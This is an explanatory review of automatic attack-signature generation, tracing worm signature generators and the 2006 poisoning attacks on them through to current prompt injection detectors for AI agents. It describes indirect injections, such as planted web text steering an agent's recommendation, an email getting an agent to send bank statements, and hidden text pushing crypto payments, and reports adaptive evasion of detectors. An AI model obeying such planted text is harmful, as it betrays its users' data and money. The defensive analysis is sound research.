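# Can automatic signature generation keep pace with evolving prompt injection attacks?

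## Signatures, worms and prompt injection

In computer security, a signature is a rule that flags an input as an attack when the input contains certain patterns. Analysts traditionally write these rules by hand after studying an attack that has already hit someone. A signature generator produces a rule from samples of an attack with little or no human work. Researchers built the first generators between 2003 and 2005 to stop network worms. Since 2022, others have tried similar methods against prompt injection, in which text makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. The difficulty in both cases is that a rule derived from known attacks has to catch later ones, which attackers are free to change.

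### Why worms outran hand-written rules

A network worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine on its own. *Autograph* (Kim and Karp, 2004) describes how a worm exploits a flaw in a remote machine's software, infects the machine, and uses it to attack others. Because each newly infected machine also looks for others to infect, infections grow exponentially until few vulnerable machines remain.

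The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database server for which Microsoft had already released a patch. Moore, Paxson and colleagues reconstructed the outbreak from traffic records in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90 percent of the machines it could infect, and it infected at least 75,000 in all. Slammer carried no destructive code, but its traffic overloaded networks and disabled databases, which led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines. The journal version of the study, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), also lists the data-entry terminals of the 911 emergency service in Bellevue, Washington, among the systems affected.

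For comparison, the number of machines infected by the Code Red worm of July 2001 doubled about every 37 minutes. Growing from one infected machine to roughly 65,000 takes sixteen doublings, which is about ten hours at Code Red's pace and a little over two minutes at Slammer's initial pace.

Hand-written signatures could not meet the second deadline. Kim and Karp describe network operators of the time noticing odd behaviour, contacting one another, searching recorded traffic for a pattern and publishing it for others to load into their filters, which took hours or longer. They also cite a simulation of a different remedy, patching, which could keep final infections below half of vulnerable machines only if it began before the worm had infected 5 percent of them.

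Operators reacted quickly to Slammer, and within an hour many sites were blocking all traffic to the port, or numbered channel, that the worm used. According to Moore and colleagues, this relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Slammer was otherwise close to ideal for filtering, because it was easy to recognise and its port had little legitimate use. The researchers concluded that defences against worms this fast had to be automatic.

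### The loop that every generator shares

In Autograph, Kim and Karp's generator, a signature is a port number plus a sequence of bytes, and a filter blocks any connection to that port that contains the sequence. Other generators look for several short strings, or fragments, at once. Both kinds of signature depend on the copies of an attack having something in common. Most worms up to 2004 sent the same bytes every time. The copies of a polymorphic worm do the same thing but differ in form, although some bytes may have to stay the same. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, point out that the flaw in the victim's software, not the worm's author, determines what a message must contain to trigger it. A part that every working copy must contain is called an invariant, and it is the natural target for a signature.

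Newsome and colleagues also describe how worm signature generators and spam filters produce a rule. An initial detector sorts unlabelled samples, such as connections arriving at a network monitor, into a suspicious pool, presumed malicious, and an innocuous pool, presumed harmless. A learner compares the two pools and produces a rule that should match the suspicious samples but not the innocuous ones. A filter then applies the rule to all traffic, and the learner updates the rule when the initial detector finds new samples.

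Building a detector automatically requires an existing detector to label examples, but the existing one can be too slow or too crude to run on every input. TaintCheck, for example, monitors a running program closely enough to recognise a successful exploit, but it slows the server badly. Autograph is faster but cruder, treating all traffic from an address as suspicious if that address has tried and failed to reach too many machines. For spam, the first detector is usually a person marking messages as junk. The learner turns a limited supply of these slow or sloppy labels into a rule fast enough to apply to every input.

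If a system has learned from ten samples and then collects ten more, Newsome and colleagues want it to learn again from all twenty. If it used only the latest ten, an attacker who kept varying the samples could stop it from ever settling on the right rule. A deeper problem is that the system is learning from what they call a "malicious teacher". Theorists who prove that learners converge quickly usually assume that the samples are chosen at random or by someone trying to help, but here the attacker writes many of them. In 2006 researchers showed that this could be enough to mislead the learner, an attack now called poisoning.

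A finished rule can flag harmless input (a false positive) or miss an attack (a false negative). Even one miss can matter, because one infected machine can infect others and one successful injection may be enough to leak a mailbox. False positives are a problem because attacks are usually rare. If one web page in 10,000 carries an attack and a rule wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless pages, it will raise about a hundred false alarms for each real attack, and whoever runs it will probably switch it off. Defenders avoided this problem with Slammer because of the port it targeted. Moore and colleagues note that if the worm had attacked ordinary web servers, a filter on the port could have done more harm than the worm itself.

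Reducing a signature's false positives tends to increase its false negatives, and vice versa. Kim and Karp warn that a sequence of only four bytes may turn up in innocent traffic. A longer sequence is less likely to do so, but it is also less likely to match a worm that varies its contents.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a low-stakes example of how text on a web page can mislead an agent. A user asks an agent to research apartments that meet certain criteria. An attacker has planted text in one listing telling the agent to pick that apartment regardless of what the user wants. If the injection works, the agent recommends a worse apartment. An agent with more access can do more harm. In another of OpenAI's examples, an email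 gets an agent to send the user's bank statements to a stranger.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives everything as one run of text. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts it with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, text that an outsider types into a web form runs as a command on the site's database. Programmers can reliably prevent this by passing the outsider's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats it as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it, whoever wrote that text. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

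Prompt injections are harder to catch with signatures than worms are. A worm has to send the particular bytes that trigger a flaw, whereas an injection can use any wording that gets the model to comply. David C is wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can rephrase endlessly.

Attackers are not entirely free to reword their attacks, though. Software developer Simon Willison (2026) summarised experiments by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on attacks that imitate the style of a model's own privileged text. Rewording the attacks to weaken the imitation cut their average success rate from 61 to 10 percent, although a human reader would have seen almost no difference. So wordings with the same meaning can differ greatly in effect, and a detector might in principle look for what the effective ones share. The researchers, however, expect defence to remain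 a game of "whack-a-mole" until models can reliably identify the source of each piece of text.

Willison coined the term prompt injection in 2022, when the attacker was typically the user. In a direct injection, someone using a translation app types a request for a pirate poem instead of a text to translate, and gets the poem. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect injection. In this kind of attack, which includes the apartment listing, the attacker plants text in a web page, email or document, without accessing the victim's system, for a model to retrieve while working for someone else. They demonstrated such attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chatbot and on code-completion tools, and found that the planted text could be invisible to a person looking at the same page.

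In November 2025 OpenAI had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique to any significant extent, but that has begun to change. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites hiding text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

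A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, Willison (2024) objected to people using the two terms interchangeably. A prompt injection attacks an application that mixes trusted instructions with untrusted text, and it need not ask for anything forbidden. Willison's example is an email that asks an assistant to forward the latest sales figures to an outside address. The same request would be ordinary if it came from the user, so a detector trained on jailbreaks may well miss it.

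Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. An injection can carry a jailbreak, and Willison notes that some jailbreaking methods also break injection defences, especially those that use AI to spot attacks.

Much of the measured evidence on learned defences concerns jailbreaks rather than injections. Some of it should also apply to injections, such as findings on how well a learner generalises from a handful of samples. Detection rates apply much less well, because jailbreaks usually involve a request for something objectionable and injections often don't.

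### Four tests of keeping pace

Four tests show whether a defence keeps pace with attacks: how soon a rule exists, how many variants of the attack it covers, how much harmless input it blocks, and whether it still works against an attacker who knows about it. A defence can pass some of these tests and fail others.

For worms, the time it took to get a rule was the most pressing of these. Even Autograph was meant to look for new signatures only about every ten minutes, which is roughly how long Slammer took to finish spreading. Kim and Karp found that generating signatures sooner raises the risk of blocking harmless connections, because worm traffic is hard to tell from ordinary traffic early in an outbreak. An injection planted on a web page probably allows more time, because it reaches agents only when they visit, and a rule that arrives a day late may still protect most of them. OpenAI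 says its monitors can be updated quickly when a new attack appears, but doesn't say how quickly.

The other three tests are easier to illustrate with figures from current tools. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reviewed widely used open-source injection detectors and found that each relies on one or more of three mechanisms: hand-written patterns, trained classifiers and lookups against stored attacks. It also measured one such detector, Munirathinam's own prompt-shield. On coverage, the tool's hand-written patterns caught about 92 percent of the attacks that openly told a model to disregard its instructions, but only 35 to 45 percent of subtler indirect injections that lacked such wording. Both results came from the same patterns and the same three public benchmarks, so a single average would have shown little about how the tool copes with variants.

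A rule's false-positive rate depends heavily on which harmless inputs it is tested on. Munirathinam added a detector that compares inputs with known attacks while allowing for synonyms. On one dataset, it improved detection without flagging any more of the 56 harmless samples. On another, of 339 harmless prompts that share vocabulary with attacks, the false-positive rate rose from 0.9 to 3.8 percent. Everyday traffic contains fewer prompts like these, so the rate in normal use would presumably be lower, though the detector could still flag people's questions about prompt injection.

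The synonym detector did worst on the last test. It caught 19 of 20 attacks at first, but none once the attacker could use knowledge of its synonym table to rewrite them. The sample is small, but a drop from 19 to 0 is too large to be noise. Combining detectors may help. In another trial, the attacker tailored 20 inputs to evade a different component, which looks for abrupt changes in writing style, and the full set of detectors still caught all 20. But that attacker targeted only one component, and an attacker could study the other published detectors in the same way.

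## 2003 to 2005: the first automatic generators

Honeycomb, Earlybird and Autograph, the first three signature generators for network worms, each produced signatures made of one long string of bytes that recurred in suspicious traffic. They differed most in how they identified suspicious traffic. This difference affected which worms each system could catch and how much harmless traffic its signatures would block.

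### One long string

*Honeycomb* (Kreibich and Crowcroft, 2003) collected traffic with a honeypot, a decoy computer that records whatever contacts it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact a decoy, so the system treated all of this traffic as suspicious. When a new connection arrived, the system compared its contents with those of earlier connections to the same port and found the longest string of bytes that both contained. If the string was long enough, the system put it into a signature.

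Kreibich and Crowcroft ran Honeycomb on an unprotected home cable connection. In 24 hours, the decoy received 224 kilobytes of traffic, and Honeycomb used it to make 25 signatures containing strings, averaging 136 bytes. The signatures included precise ones for Slammer, based on six copies of the worm, and for Code Red II, based on three. Honeycomb had no innocuous pool of ordinary traffic to compare its signatures with, so the test gives no false-positive rate. Kreibich and Crowcroft warn that long byte sequences built into some protocols could end up in signatures. A decoy also can't capture a worm until the worm reaches it.

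Earlybird examined all the traffic on a network instead. Singh, Estan and colleagues (2004) reasoned in *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* that the same string rarely travels from many senders to many recipients unless a worm is carrying it. Their system counted 40-byte strings. If a string recurred more than about three times within a minute, Earlybird began counting the different addresses that sent and received it, and reported the string as a signature when both counts passed 30.

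Counting every string would have overwhelmed the processor, so Earlybird tracked only one in every 64 possible strings. It could miss a worm if none of the tracked strings fell within the part that stayed the same from copy to copy. The chance of catching a worm was 55 percent if that part was 100 bytes long, 92 percent at 200 bytes and over 99 percent at 400. All the worms circulating in 2004 had at least 400 unchanging bytes, so Earlybird was unlikely to miss them, but its design depended on the unchanging part being long.

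Earlybird had the most realistic trial of the three. It ran for eight months on part of the University of California, San Diego network, monitoring about 5,000 machines, and detected every worm outbreak that the public security mailing lists reported in that time. It produced signatures for some worms hours or days before anyone published one. It detected Slammer, by then long established on the internet, within five seconds. Lowering the address threshold from 30 to 2 cut this to one second but produced about a hundred times as many signatures, most of them probably false. Kibvu.B, which appeared in May 2004 and spread less aggressively, took about 40 minutes to reach the threshold of 30 destinations on the network.

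Nearly all of Earlybird's false positives were standard headers from email and web traffic. The researchers found more than 2,000 such strings and put them on a list of exceptions, since blocking even some of them could have cut off much of the web. Spam and popular files on the BitTorrent file-sharing network also looked like worms, because they too travel from many senders to many recipients. Singh and colleagues saw that an attacker could exploit this by sending out fake worm traffic that contained passages from an unpublished document, which might get Earlybird to block the document's release.

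Autograph identified suspicious senders by their failed connections. It split each suspicious connection into blocks, ending a block wherever the bytes matched a preset pattern. Inserting a byte into the worm therefore changed only one block, whereas it would have shifted all the later ones if the blocks had a fixed length. Autograph used the most common block as its first signature, set aside the connections containing that block, and repeated the process until its signatures covered a chosen share of the suspicious connections.

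Kim and Karp tested the quality of these signatures on a day of web traffic at a research institute in Berkeley. Of about 102,000 connections, 1,396 carried worms. Roughly 5 percent of the suspicious pool consisted of harmless samples that the initial detector had misjudged. When Autograph's signatures had to cover between 90 and 94.8 percent of the pool, they caught every worm connection and flagged nothing harmless. Above that range, Autograph began to make signatures from the harmless samples. Because Kim and Karp tested the signatures on the same day's traffic that had produced them, the result doesn't show that an operator could have picked a perfect setting in advance. They expected the range to differ elsewhere.

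They measured speed by simulating a worm like Code Red spreading among 338,652 vulnerable machines. A typical monitor working alone needed more than 9,000 seconds to collect five copies of the worm, and by then over a quarter of the machines were infected. With 63 monitors at different sites, the first to collect five copies did so in just under 4,000 seconds. Sharing the addresses of suspicious senders reduced this to about 1,500 seconds. In a further simulation, which mixed the worm with real background traffic, one setting produced a signature before 2 percent of the machines were infected, and none of its signatures flagged harmless traffic.

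So most of the gain in speed came from cooperation between sites, and that gain was enough against a worm that spread as fast as Code Red. Autograph handled only traffic sent over TCP, the protocol used for web and email, so it would not have helped against Slammer, which used a different protocol.

### Why changing copies defeat a single string

A polymorphic worm defeats all three systems if no long string survives from one copy to the next. Kim and Karp tested a mild version of this problem by randomising all of Code Red II except its opening command and a 56-byte sequence that triggered the flaw. Autograph could find the fixed part only when set to use short blocks, which are more likely to occur in harmless traffic.

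A year before *Paragraph*, *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) addressed the harder case, in which only a few bytes stay fixed in any one place. Virus authors already routinely disguised their code with tools that anyone could download, and the three researchers thought it was pure luck that worm authors had not done the same. Many in the field expected signatures to become useless once worm authors started disguising their code too.

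Newsome and colleagues disagreed, because worm authors have less freedom to disguise their code than virus authors do. A virus is a file that someone runs, so its author can disguise every byte as long as the program still works. A worm must also contain whatever triggers the flaw it exploits.

They identified two main sources of invariants. One is protocol framing, the keywords and markers without which the receiving program would reject the message or process it differently. The other is the value that the attack writes over an address in the program's memory. Many attacks send more data than the program has set aside room for, and the excess overwrites a return address, the location where the program continues after finishing its current task. Only a narrow range of values will send the program to the attacker's code, so at least the leading bytes of the address tend to stay the same.

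In a survey of more than fifteen known flaws, attacks on nearly all of them had to include some invariant content. An attack on one flaw in the Apache web server, for example, had to contain the words "GET" and "HTTP/1.1", the header "Host:" twice, and a suitable return address. The researchers did not claim that this was true of every flaw, and some of the web worms described from 2007 onwards had few fixed parts.

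Each of these invariants is a poor signature by itself. Every web browser sends "GET" and "Host:". A return address is only two to four bytes long, and Newsome and colleagues found the return-address bytes of real worms in harmless web traffic at an Intel laboratory. But few harmless messages contain all the invariants, so Polygraph looked for several fragments at once.

### Three kinds of rule

Polygraph began by collecting every string of at least two bytes that appeared in at least three of the suspicious samples. From these fragments it could build three kinds of rule:

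- An unordered set (a "conjunction signature") matches an input that contains all the fragments, wherever they are.
- An ordered sequence (a "token-subsequence signature") matches only if the fragments also appear in a given order, with anything or nothing between them.
- A Bayes score gives each fragment a weight and matches if the weights of the fragments present add up to more than a threshold.

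To see how they differ, suppose that the suspicious pool consists of three request lines, invented for this example and harmless:

```
GET /k7/lamp/p2x/teal/9
GET /b/lamp/w/teal/mm40
GET /3qd/lamp/zz8/teal/c
```

All three lines share the fragments `GET /`, `/lamp/` and `/teal/`, and the rest is filler that changes from line to line. A generator limited to one string would have to use either `/lamp/` or `/teal/`, and on a furniture shop's website either one would block real customers.

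The unordered rule is the set of all three fragments. It would still flag the customer request `GET /teal/sofa/lamp/2`, which contains them all.

The ordered rule is `GET /`, then `/lamp/`, then `/teal/`. It lets that customer's request through because `/teal/` comes before `/lamp/` in the request. To derive such a rule from real samples, Polygraph aligned the samples one after another and kept what matched in the same order, with a penalty for every gap because scattered matches often occur by chance. Four particular single bytes appear in a given order in about 55 percent of random 1,000-byte strings, whereas a particular run of three bytes appears in only about 0.006 percent.

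The Bayes rule weights each fragment by how much more common it is in the suspicious pool than in the innocuous pool:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{\text{fragments present}} \log \frac{P(\text{fragment} \mid \text{suspicious})}{P(\text{fragment} \mid \text{innocuous})}$$

Suppose that `GET /` appears in every harmless request, `/lamp/` in 1 in 100 and `/teal/` in 1 in 1,000. All three appear in every suspicious sample, so with base-10 logarithms their weights are log(1/1) = 0, log(1/0.01) = 2 and log(1/0.001) = 3. Each suspicious sample scores 5. With a threshold of 4, a request containing only one of `/lamp/` and `/teal/` passes. The request from the customer looking for a teal sofa does not pass, because it also scores 5 when the order of the fragments is not counted.

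In return, the Bayes rule can match an attack that lacks one of the fragments. If `/oak/` had also appeared in two of the three suspicious lines and in 1 in 1,000 harmless requests, its weight would be log(0.667/0.001), or about 2.8. A new variant with `/lamp/` and `/oak/` but no `/teal/` would score 4.8 and be caught, while the other two rules would miss it.

Adding the weights treats the fragments as independent, which is only roughly true of real traffic. Polygraph automatically set the threshold to the value that caught the most suspicious samples while flagging no more than a fixed share of the innocuous pool, 0.001 percent in the tests.

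### Separating worms from noise

The unordered and ordered rules both require every fragment to appear in every sample, so a single stray sample can ruin them. If `GET /help` were added to the three lines above, the only fragment common to all four would be `GET /`, which would match almost any web request. Two different worms in the same pool would cause the same problem.

Polygraph's solution was to sort the suspicious pool into clusters and derive a rule for each:

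1. Start with every sample in a cluster of its own.
2. For each pair of clusters, work out the rule that would result from merging them, and check how much of the innocuous pool it would flag.
3. Merge the pair whose rule flags the least, since samples that share something rare probably belong together.
4. Repeat until every possible merger would flag too much harmless traffic.
5. Publish the rules from clusters with at least three samples.

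The clustering method never undoes a merger, so an early mistake can spoil the final rules. It is also slow, because the work grows with the square of the number of samples. Deriving each kind of rule from 100 samples took less than ten seconds without clustering, but deriving rules from 25 samples with clustering took up to ten minutes, which is too slow for a worm like Slammer.

The Bayes rule needed no clustering. A fragment counted if it appeared in at least 20 percent of the suspicious pool, so the rest of the pool could be noise.

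### How well Polygraph did

No polymorphic worm had yet appeared on the internet, so Newsome and colleagues made their own from three real attacks, two on web servers and one on BIND, a program that translates internet names into addresses. They filled every byte that was free to vary with random values. This made the test hard in one respect, because real disguising tools leave some patterns of their own, but the random values were not chosen to mislead the signature generator.

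For the web attacks, the innocuous pool held 45,111 requests recorded over five days. The researchers measured false positives on a separate set of 125,301 requests, which they began recording ten days after the first set ended. For BIND, they used 500,000 harmless requests to derive the rules and a million to test them. The suspicious pools held between 2 and 100 worm samples.

With only two samples, Polygraph's rules included features the samples shared by chance and missed every new copy of the worm. With three or more, Polygraph found the right rule every time and missed no copies. The false-positive rates for two of the attacks were as follows:

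| Rule | Apache web server | BIND |
|---|---|---|
| Longest common string | 92.5% | 0.3279% |
| Best single string | 0.008% | 0.0023% |
| Unordered set | 0.0024% | 0% |
| Ordered sequence | 0.0008% | 0% |
| Bayes score | 0.008% | 0.0023% |

The longest string common to the Apache samples was "HTTP/1.1" and a line ending, which explains the 92.5 percent. A fairer comparison is with the best single string, which the researchers found by trying them all. For Apache, this was two bytes of the return address. It flagged about ten of the 125,301 harmless requests, while the unordered set flagged three and the ordered sequence flagged one. Combining fragments helped, but these differences amount to a few requests from one laboratory. The Bayes rule gave almost all its weight to the return address, so in practice it was equivalent to the best single string.

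Newsome and colleagues then added noise to pools containing five worm samples. The Bayes rule was unaffected until noise made up 80 percent of the pool. Above that, the worm's fragments fell below the 20 percent cut-off, and the rule missed every worm. The clustered rules still caught every worm at 91 percent noise. By then, however, Polygraph was also making rules from harmless web requests that happened to resemble one another, and these rules flagged about 1 percent of harmless web traffic.

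The 80 percent figure therefore describes the Bayes rule with one particular setting and with noise that the researchers drew at random from ordinary traffic. In 2006 other researchers showed that an attacker who chose the noise could do much more damage with much less of it.

Newsome and colleagues tested one way of misleading the learner. They filled about 900 free bytes of the Apache attack with only two values instead of random ones, which created many accidental matches between samples. The unordered and ordered rules then needed more samples before they stopped missing new copies, but the Bayes rule still worked. Because each kind of rule had done best in at least one case, they recommended generating all three and using whichever seemed to make the fewest errors.

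### Hamsa and a guarantee with conditions

The evidence for Polygraph was entirely experimental. In *Hamsa* (2006), Li, Sanghi and colleagues wanted a faster generator whose performance they could prove, even against an attacker who could choose everything in the worm except its invariants.

Hamsa's rules are unordered sets that also count repetitions, so a rule can require "Host:" twice. Li and colleagues left out order because an attacker can confuse an ordered rule by scattering extra copies of the invariants through the rest of the message. They proved that finding the best rule of this type in a noisy pool is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently in every case, so they looked for an assumption that would make the problem manageable.

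Hamsa relies on the invariants being fairly rare in normal traffic, especially in combination. In the paper's example, at least one invariant appears in at most 20 percent of normal messages. Some second invariant appears together with it in at most 8 percent, and adding a third, fourth and fifth lowers the limit to 4, 2 and 1 percent. Hamsa builds its rule one fragment at a time. At each step it considers only fragments that keep the share of normal messages the rule matches within that step's limit, and adds the one that lets the rule match the most suspicious samples. It stops when the rule flags little enough normal traffic.

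A wrong choice can do only limited harm. For example, suppose a pool of 100 samples contains 90 worms and 10 pieces of noise. At every step, the generator could choose a true invariant, which would lose no worms. It will choose a different fragment only if that fragment matches at least as many samples in total, so the fragment must match a piece of noise for each worm it loses. If the noise resembles normal traffic, the first fragment can match at most 20 percent of it, or two samples, and so can lose at most two worms. The later steps can lose at most 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The total is at most 3.5 worms out of 90, a false-negative rate of no more than 3.89 percent.

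In general, if the limits add up to σ and a fraction *n* of the pool is noise, the false-negative rate is at most σ*n*/(1 − *n*). With the same limits, this bound is 1.84 percent at 5 percent noise, 8.75 percent at 20 percent, and 35 percent at 50 percent. Above about 74 percent noise, the rule could miss every worm without exceeding the bound. The bound therefore offers no assurance at the noise levels where Polygraph's clustered rules still worked in experiments.

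Hamsa did much better in tests than its worst case. Li and colleagues tried it on five artificial polymorphic worms, two of which they made with publicly available disguising tools. They mixed in up to 70 percent noise and checked the resulting signatures against 5,000 new copies of each worm and 16 gigabytes of normal traffic. The signatures caught every worm copy. Three flagged no normal traffic, and the two for the tool-made worms flagged 0.06 and 0.18 percent of it.

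Signatures for those two worms also required more samples. The tools padded the worms with pieces of English words, so in a small pool the letters "ER" could look like an invariant even though only 95 percent of copies contained them. A signature that included "ER" missed the other 5 percent. Li and colleagues therefore recommended collecting about 100 samples of an unknown worm, far more than Polygraph's three. Collecting that many could delay a signature early in an outbreak, when copies are scarce.

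Once it had samples, Hamsa generated signatures 64 to 361 times as fast as Polygraph in direct comparisons. An optimised version took about six seconds to process 500 samples with 20 percent noise, provided the normal traffic was already in memory.

The systems differed most strikingly when Li and colleagues attacked both. They put 40 fragments from the harmless requests in the suspicious pool into each copy of a worm, using different fragments for different copies. Each copy then resembled the noise more than it resembled the other copies, which confuses clustering. In two trials, with a pool of 50 samples, half of them noise, Hamsa found the right signature and Polygraph's signatures missed every worm. Two trials are few, and a real attacker would not know exactly which harmless requests were in the pool. Still, the attack fits Hamsa's model, in which the attacker controls everything but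 the invariants, and Polygraph had no comparable protection.

Hamsa's guarantee holds only if the invariants exist and are rare enough. Li and colleagues accepted that a worm could in principle have none, and that it would then evade any system that looks only at content, but they thought such worms unlikely in practice. The guarantee also requires that an attacker cannot do any of the following:

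- choose which copies of the worm reach Hamsa;
- choose which of those copies the initial detector recognises;
- change how often fragments appear in normal traffic;
- choose which harmless messages end up in the suspicious pool.

Some of these conditions are easier to defend than others. Collecting worms at many sites makes it harder for an attacker to control which copies Hamsa receives, and drawing normal traffic from randomly chosen periods makes it harder to tamper with the innocuous pool. Li and colleagues had no remedy for the last condition. They acknowledged that a newly published attack could put any amount of chosen noise into the suspicious pool, and left the design of a detector that could resist it as an open question.

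## 2006: attackers mislead the rule learner

A signature generator works only from bytes. If every sample of a worm contains the same string, the bytes don't show whether the worm needs that string or its author planted it for the generator to find. An attacker who writes the samples can therefore act as a malicious teacher.

An attacker can mislead the signature generator by getting harmless messages labelled as attacks, or by adding misleading features to correctly labelled attacks. An attacker who doesn't want to spread a worm can also try to make the generator block legitimate traffic. Researchers published attacks of all these kinds in 2006, and a defence against one often does little against another.

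### Harmless messages labelled as attacks

Polygraph's Bayes rule tolerated up to 80 percent random noise in the suspicious pool. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) tested the effect of noise chosen by the attacker.

In this attack, each copy of the worm travels with one or two dummy messages. A dummy doesn't have to exploit anything, so it can resemble the worm in everything except the invariants. Most initial detectors of the time, including honeypots and Autograph's detector, would have put both the worm and the dummies in the suspicious pool, because they didn't check whether a particular message could infect a machine.

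The dummies disrupt Polygraph's clustering, which merges samples whose shared fragments are rarest in harmless traffic. If a worm copy shares rarer fragments with its own dummy than with other worm copies, Polygraph pairs it with the dummy, and the resulting rule leaves out the invariants. The Bayes rule doesn't use clustering, but the dummies can make strings from ordinary web requests look typical of the worm. Harmless requests containing those strings then score higher than the worm.

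Polygraph's software was not public, so Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description and tried it on one of the original Apache attacks. Each suspicious pool held five worm copies with either one dummy per copy (50 percent noise) or two (67 percent). An unordered or ordered rule failed if it did not match the worm. A Bayes rule failed if it could catch the worm only by flagging more than 1 percent of the innocuous pool. The researchers ran two series of tests, which differed in the strings that the dummies contained. The table gives the share of runs in which each rule failed:

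| Rule | 50% noise, first series (45 runs) | 50% noise, second series (20 runs) | 67% noise, first series (45 runs) | 67% noise, second series (20 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered set | 73.3% | 65% | 88.9% | 95% |
| Ordered sequence | 60.0% | 40% | 73.3% | 90% |
| Bayes score | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| All three at once | 44.4% | 20% | 62.2% | 85% |

The bottom row matters most because Polygraph's designers had recommended generating all three rules and using the best. At 50 percent noise, at least one rule still worked in more than half the runs of each series. Perdisci and colleagues write that this much noise could defeat Polygraph "a majority of the times", which is true of most of the individual rules but not of the whole system. Their more careful claim, that 50 percent noise stops Polygraph from reliably producing useful rules, is correct. A generator that fails in 20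 to 44 percent of runs is a poor defence against a worm, and an operator would still have to identify the rules that worked.

The Bayes rule did worst. In a separate test with ten worm copies and ten dummies, the highest threshold that caught any worms flagged 11.74 percent of the 100,459 harmless requests in the innocuous pool. The worm's real invariants appeared together in only seven of those requests, or 0.007 percent, so the dummies caused almost all of the false positives.

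Perdisci and colleagues doubted that an operator could stop the attack by discarding messages that contain the offending strings. They found about 300 suitable strings in a sample of 5,000 web requests, and an attacker could switch between them. A filter broad enough to cover them all would take substantial resources and might remove fragments needed for a good rule. They also considered changing the scoring so that each byte of a message could count towards only one fragment, which they expected to reduce the false positives but not reliably stop the attack. They thought the underlying fault was in the initial detector, and that any generator that accepted its output without checking it would have the same problem. They ran experiments only on Polygraph, so their claim about other generators rests on argument.

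### Real attacks with misleading features

In *Paragraph*, Newsome and colleagues, who had also designed Polygraph, showed that attackers could mislead the rule learner even if a detector recognised only genuine exploits and so kept the dummies out.

In the earlier example, Polygraph would learn from three invented request lines to look for `GET /`, `/lamp/` and `/teal/`. If all three lines had also contained `/oak/`, the unordered rule would have required that too. It would then miss a later line without `/oak/`, even though every training sample was genuine and correctly labelled.

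Newsome and colleagues call an unnecessary feature of this kind a red herring. When the attacker stops using one, the current rule misses every new copy of the worm. The generator recovers once it collects a copy without that feature, but the attacker can then drop another. A simpler version of the attack varies the red herrings at random from copy to copy, so the attacker doesn't need to know when a new rule comes out. The samples still share some red herrings by chance, and the rule requires those. The researchers tried this version with a real exploit against a small web server, and Polygraph's rule missed new copies at the rates they had calculated.

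To estimate the damage, they modelled a worm that probes internet addresses at random, with 1,000,000 vulnerable machines and a generator watching 1,000 addresses. They assumed, in the defender's favour, that the generator recognises every worm copy that reaches a watched address and updates every filter instantly.

A random probe is as likely to hit any one vulnerable machine as any one watched address. For every probe that reaches one of the 1,000 watched addresses, then, each vulnerable machine receives on average a thousandth of a probe. If the generator's rules are useless until it has collected *s* samples, the share of vulnerable machines infected by that time is roughly

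$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{1000}\right)^{s}$$

Newsome and colleagues assumed that the generator needed five samples against a polymorphic worm without red herrings. That worm infected 4,990 machines, about 0.5 percent of the total. (The paper misprints this share as .0499 percent in one place.) When the worm dropped its red herrings one at a time, the generator needed 400 samples, and the worm infected about 330,000 machines, or 33 percent. The random version infected up to 305,000.

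The worm's speed makes no difference in this model, because a faster worm also delivers samples faster. Watching 10,000 addresses instead of 1,000 would reduce the 33 percent to about 4 percent, by the formula above. But that is a large investment for the defender, and the attacker can respond by adding more red herrings, which take only some extra bytes. Real updates also take time to produce and distribute. If each new rule took a minute, a worm that dropped its red herrings one at a time could spread unhindered for at least 400 minutes.

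Clustering doesn't help with red herrings. If the generator splits the worm copies into smaller groups, the copies in each group share more features by accident, and the resulting rules are even narrower.

Hamsa coped better because it stops adding fragments once its rule flags little enough normal traffic, so it picks up fewer red herrings. In one comparison using the random version, with each system learning from 100 samples, Hamsa's rule missed 5 percent of new copies and Polygraph's unordered rule missed 70 percent. An attacker who could also put noise into the suspicious pool could still force Hamsa to relearn repeatedly. Newsome and colleagues also noticed that Hamsa's guarantee limits how many of the worms already in the suspicious pool the rule will miss, but doesn't necessarily cover copies that arrive later.

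### Why no threshold saved the Bayes rule

The Bayes rule resisted both versions of the red herring attack because Polygraph bases its threshold on the scores of harmless messages. Red herrings that never occur in harmless traffic raise the worm's score but don't change the threshold. When the attacker drops them, the score falls to what it would have been without them, which is still high enough for the rule to match. If Polygraph had set the threshold just below the scores of the worms it had seen, dropping a single red herring would have let the worm through.

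This protection fails if the misleading features also occur together in a small share of harmless messages. Those messages contain all of the features, while each worm copy contains only some, so the messages can score higher than the worm.

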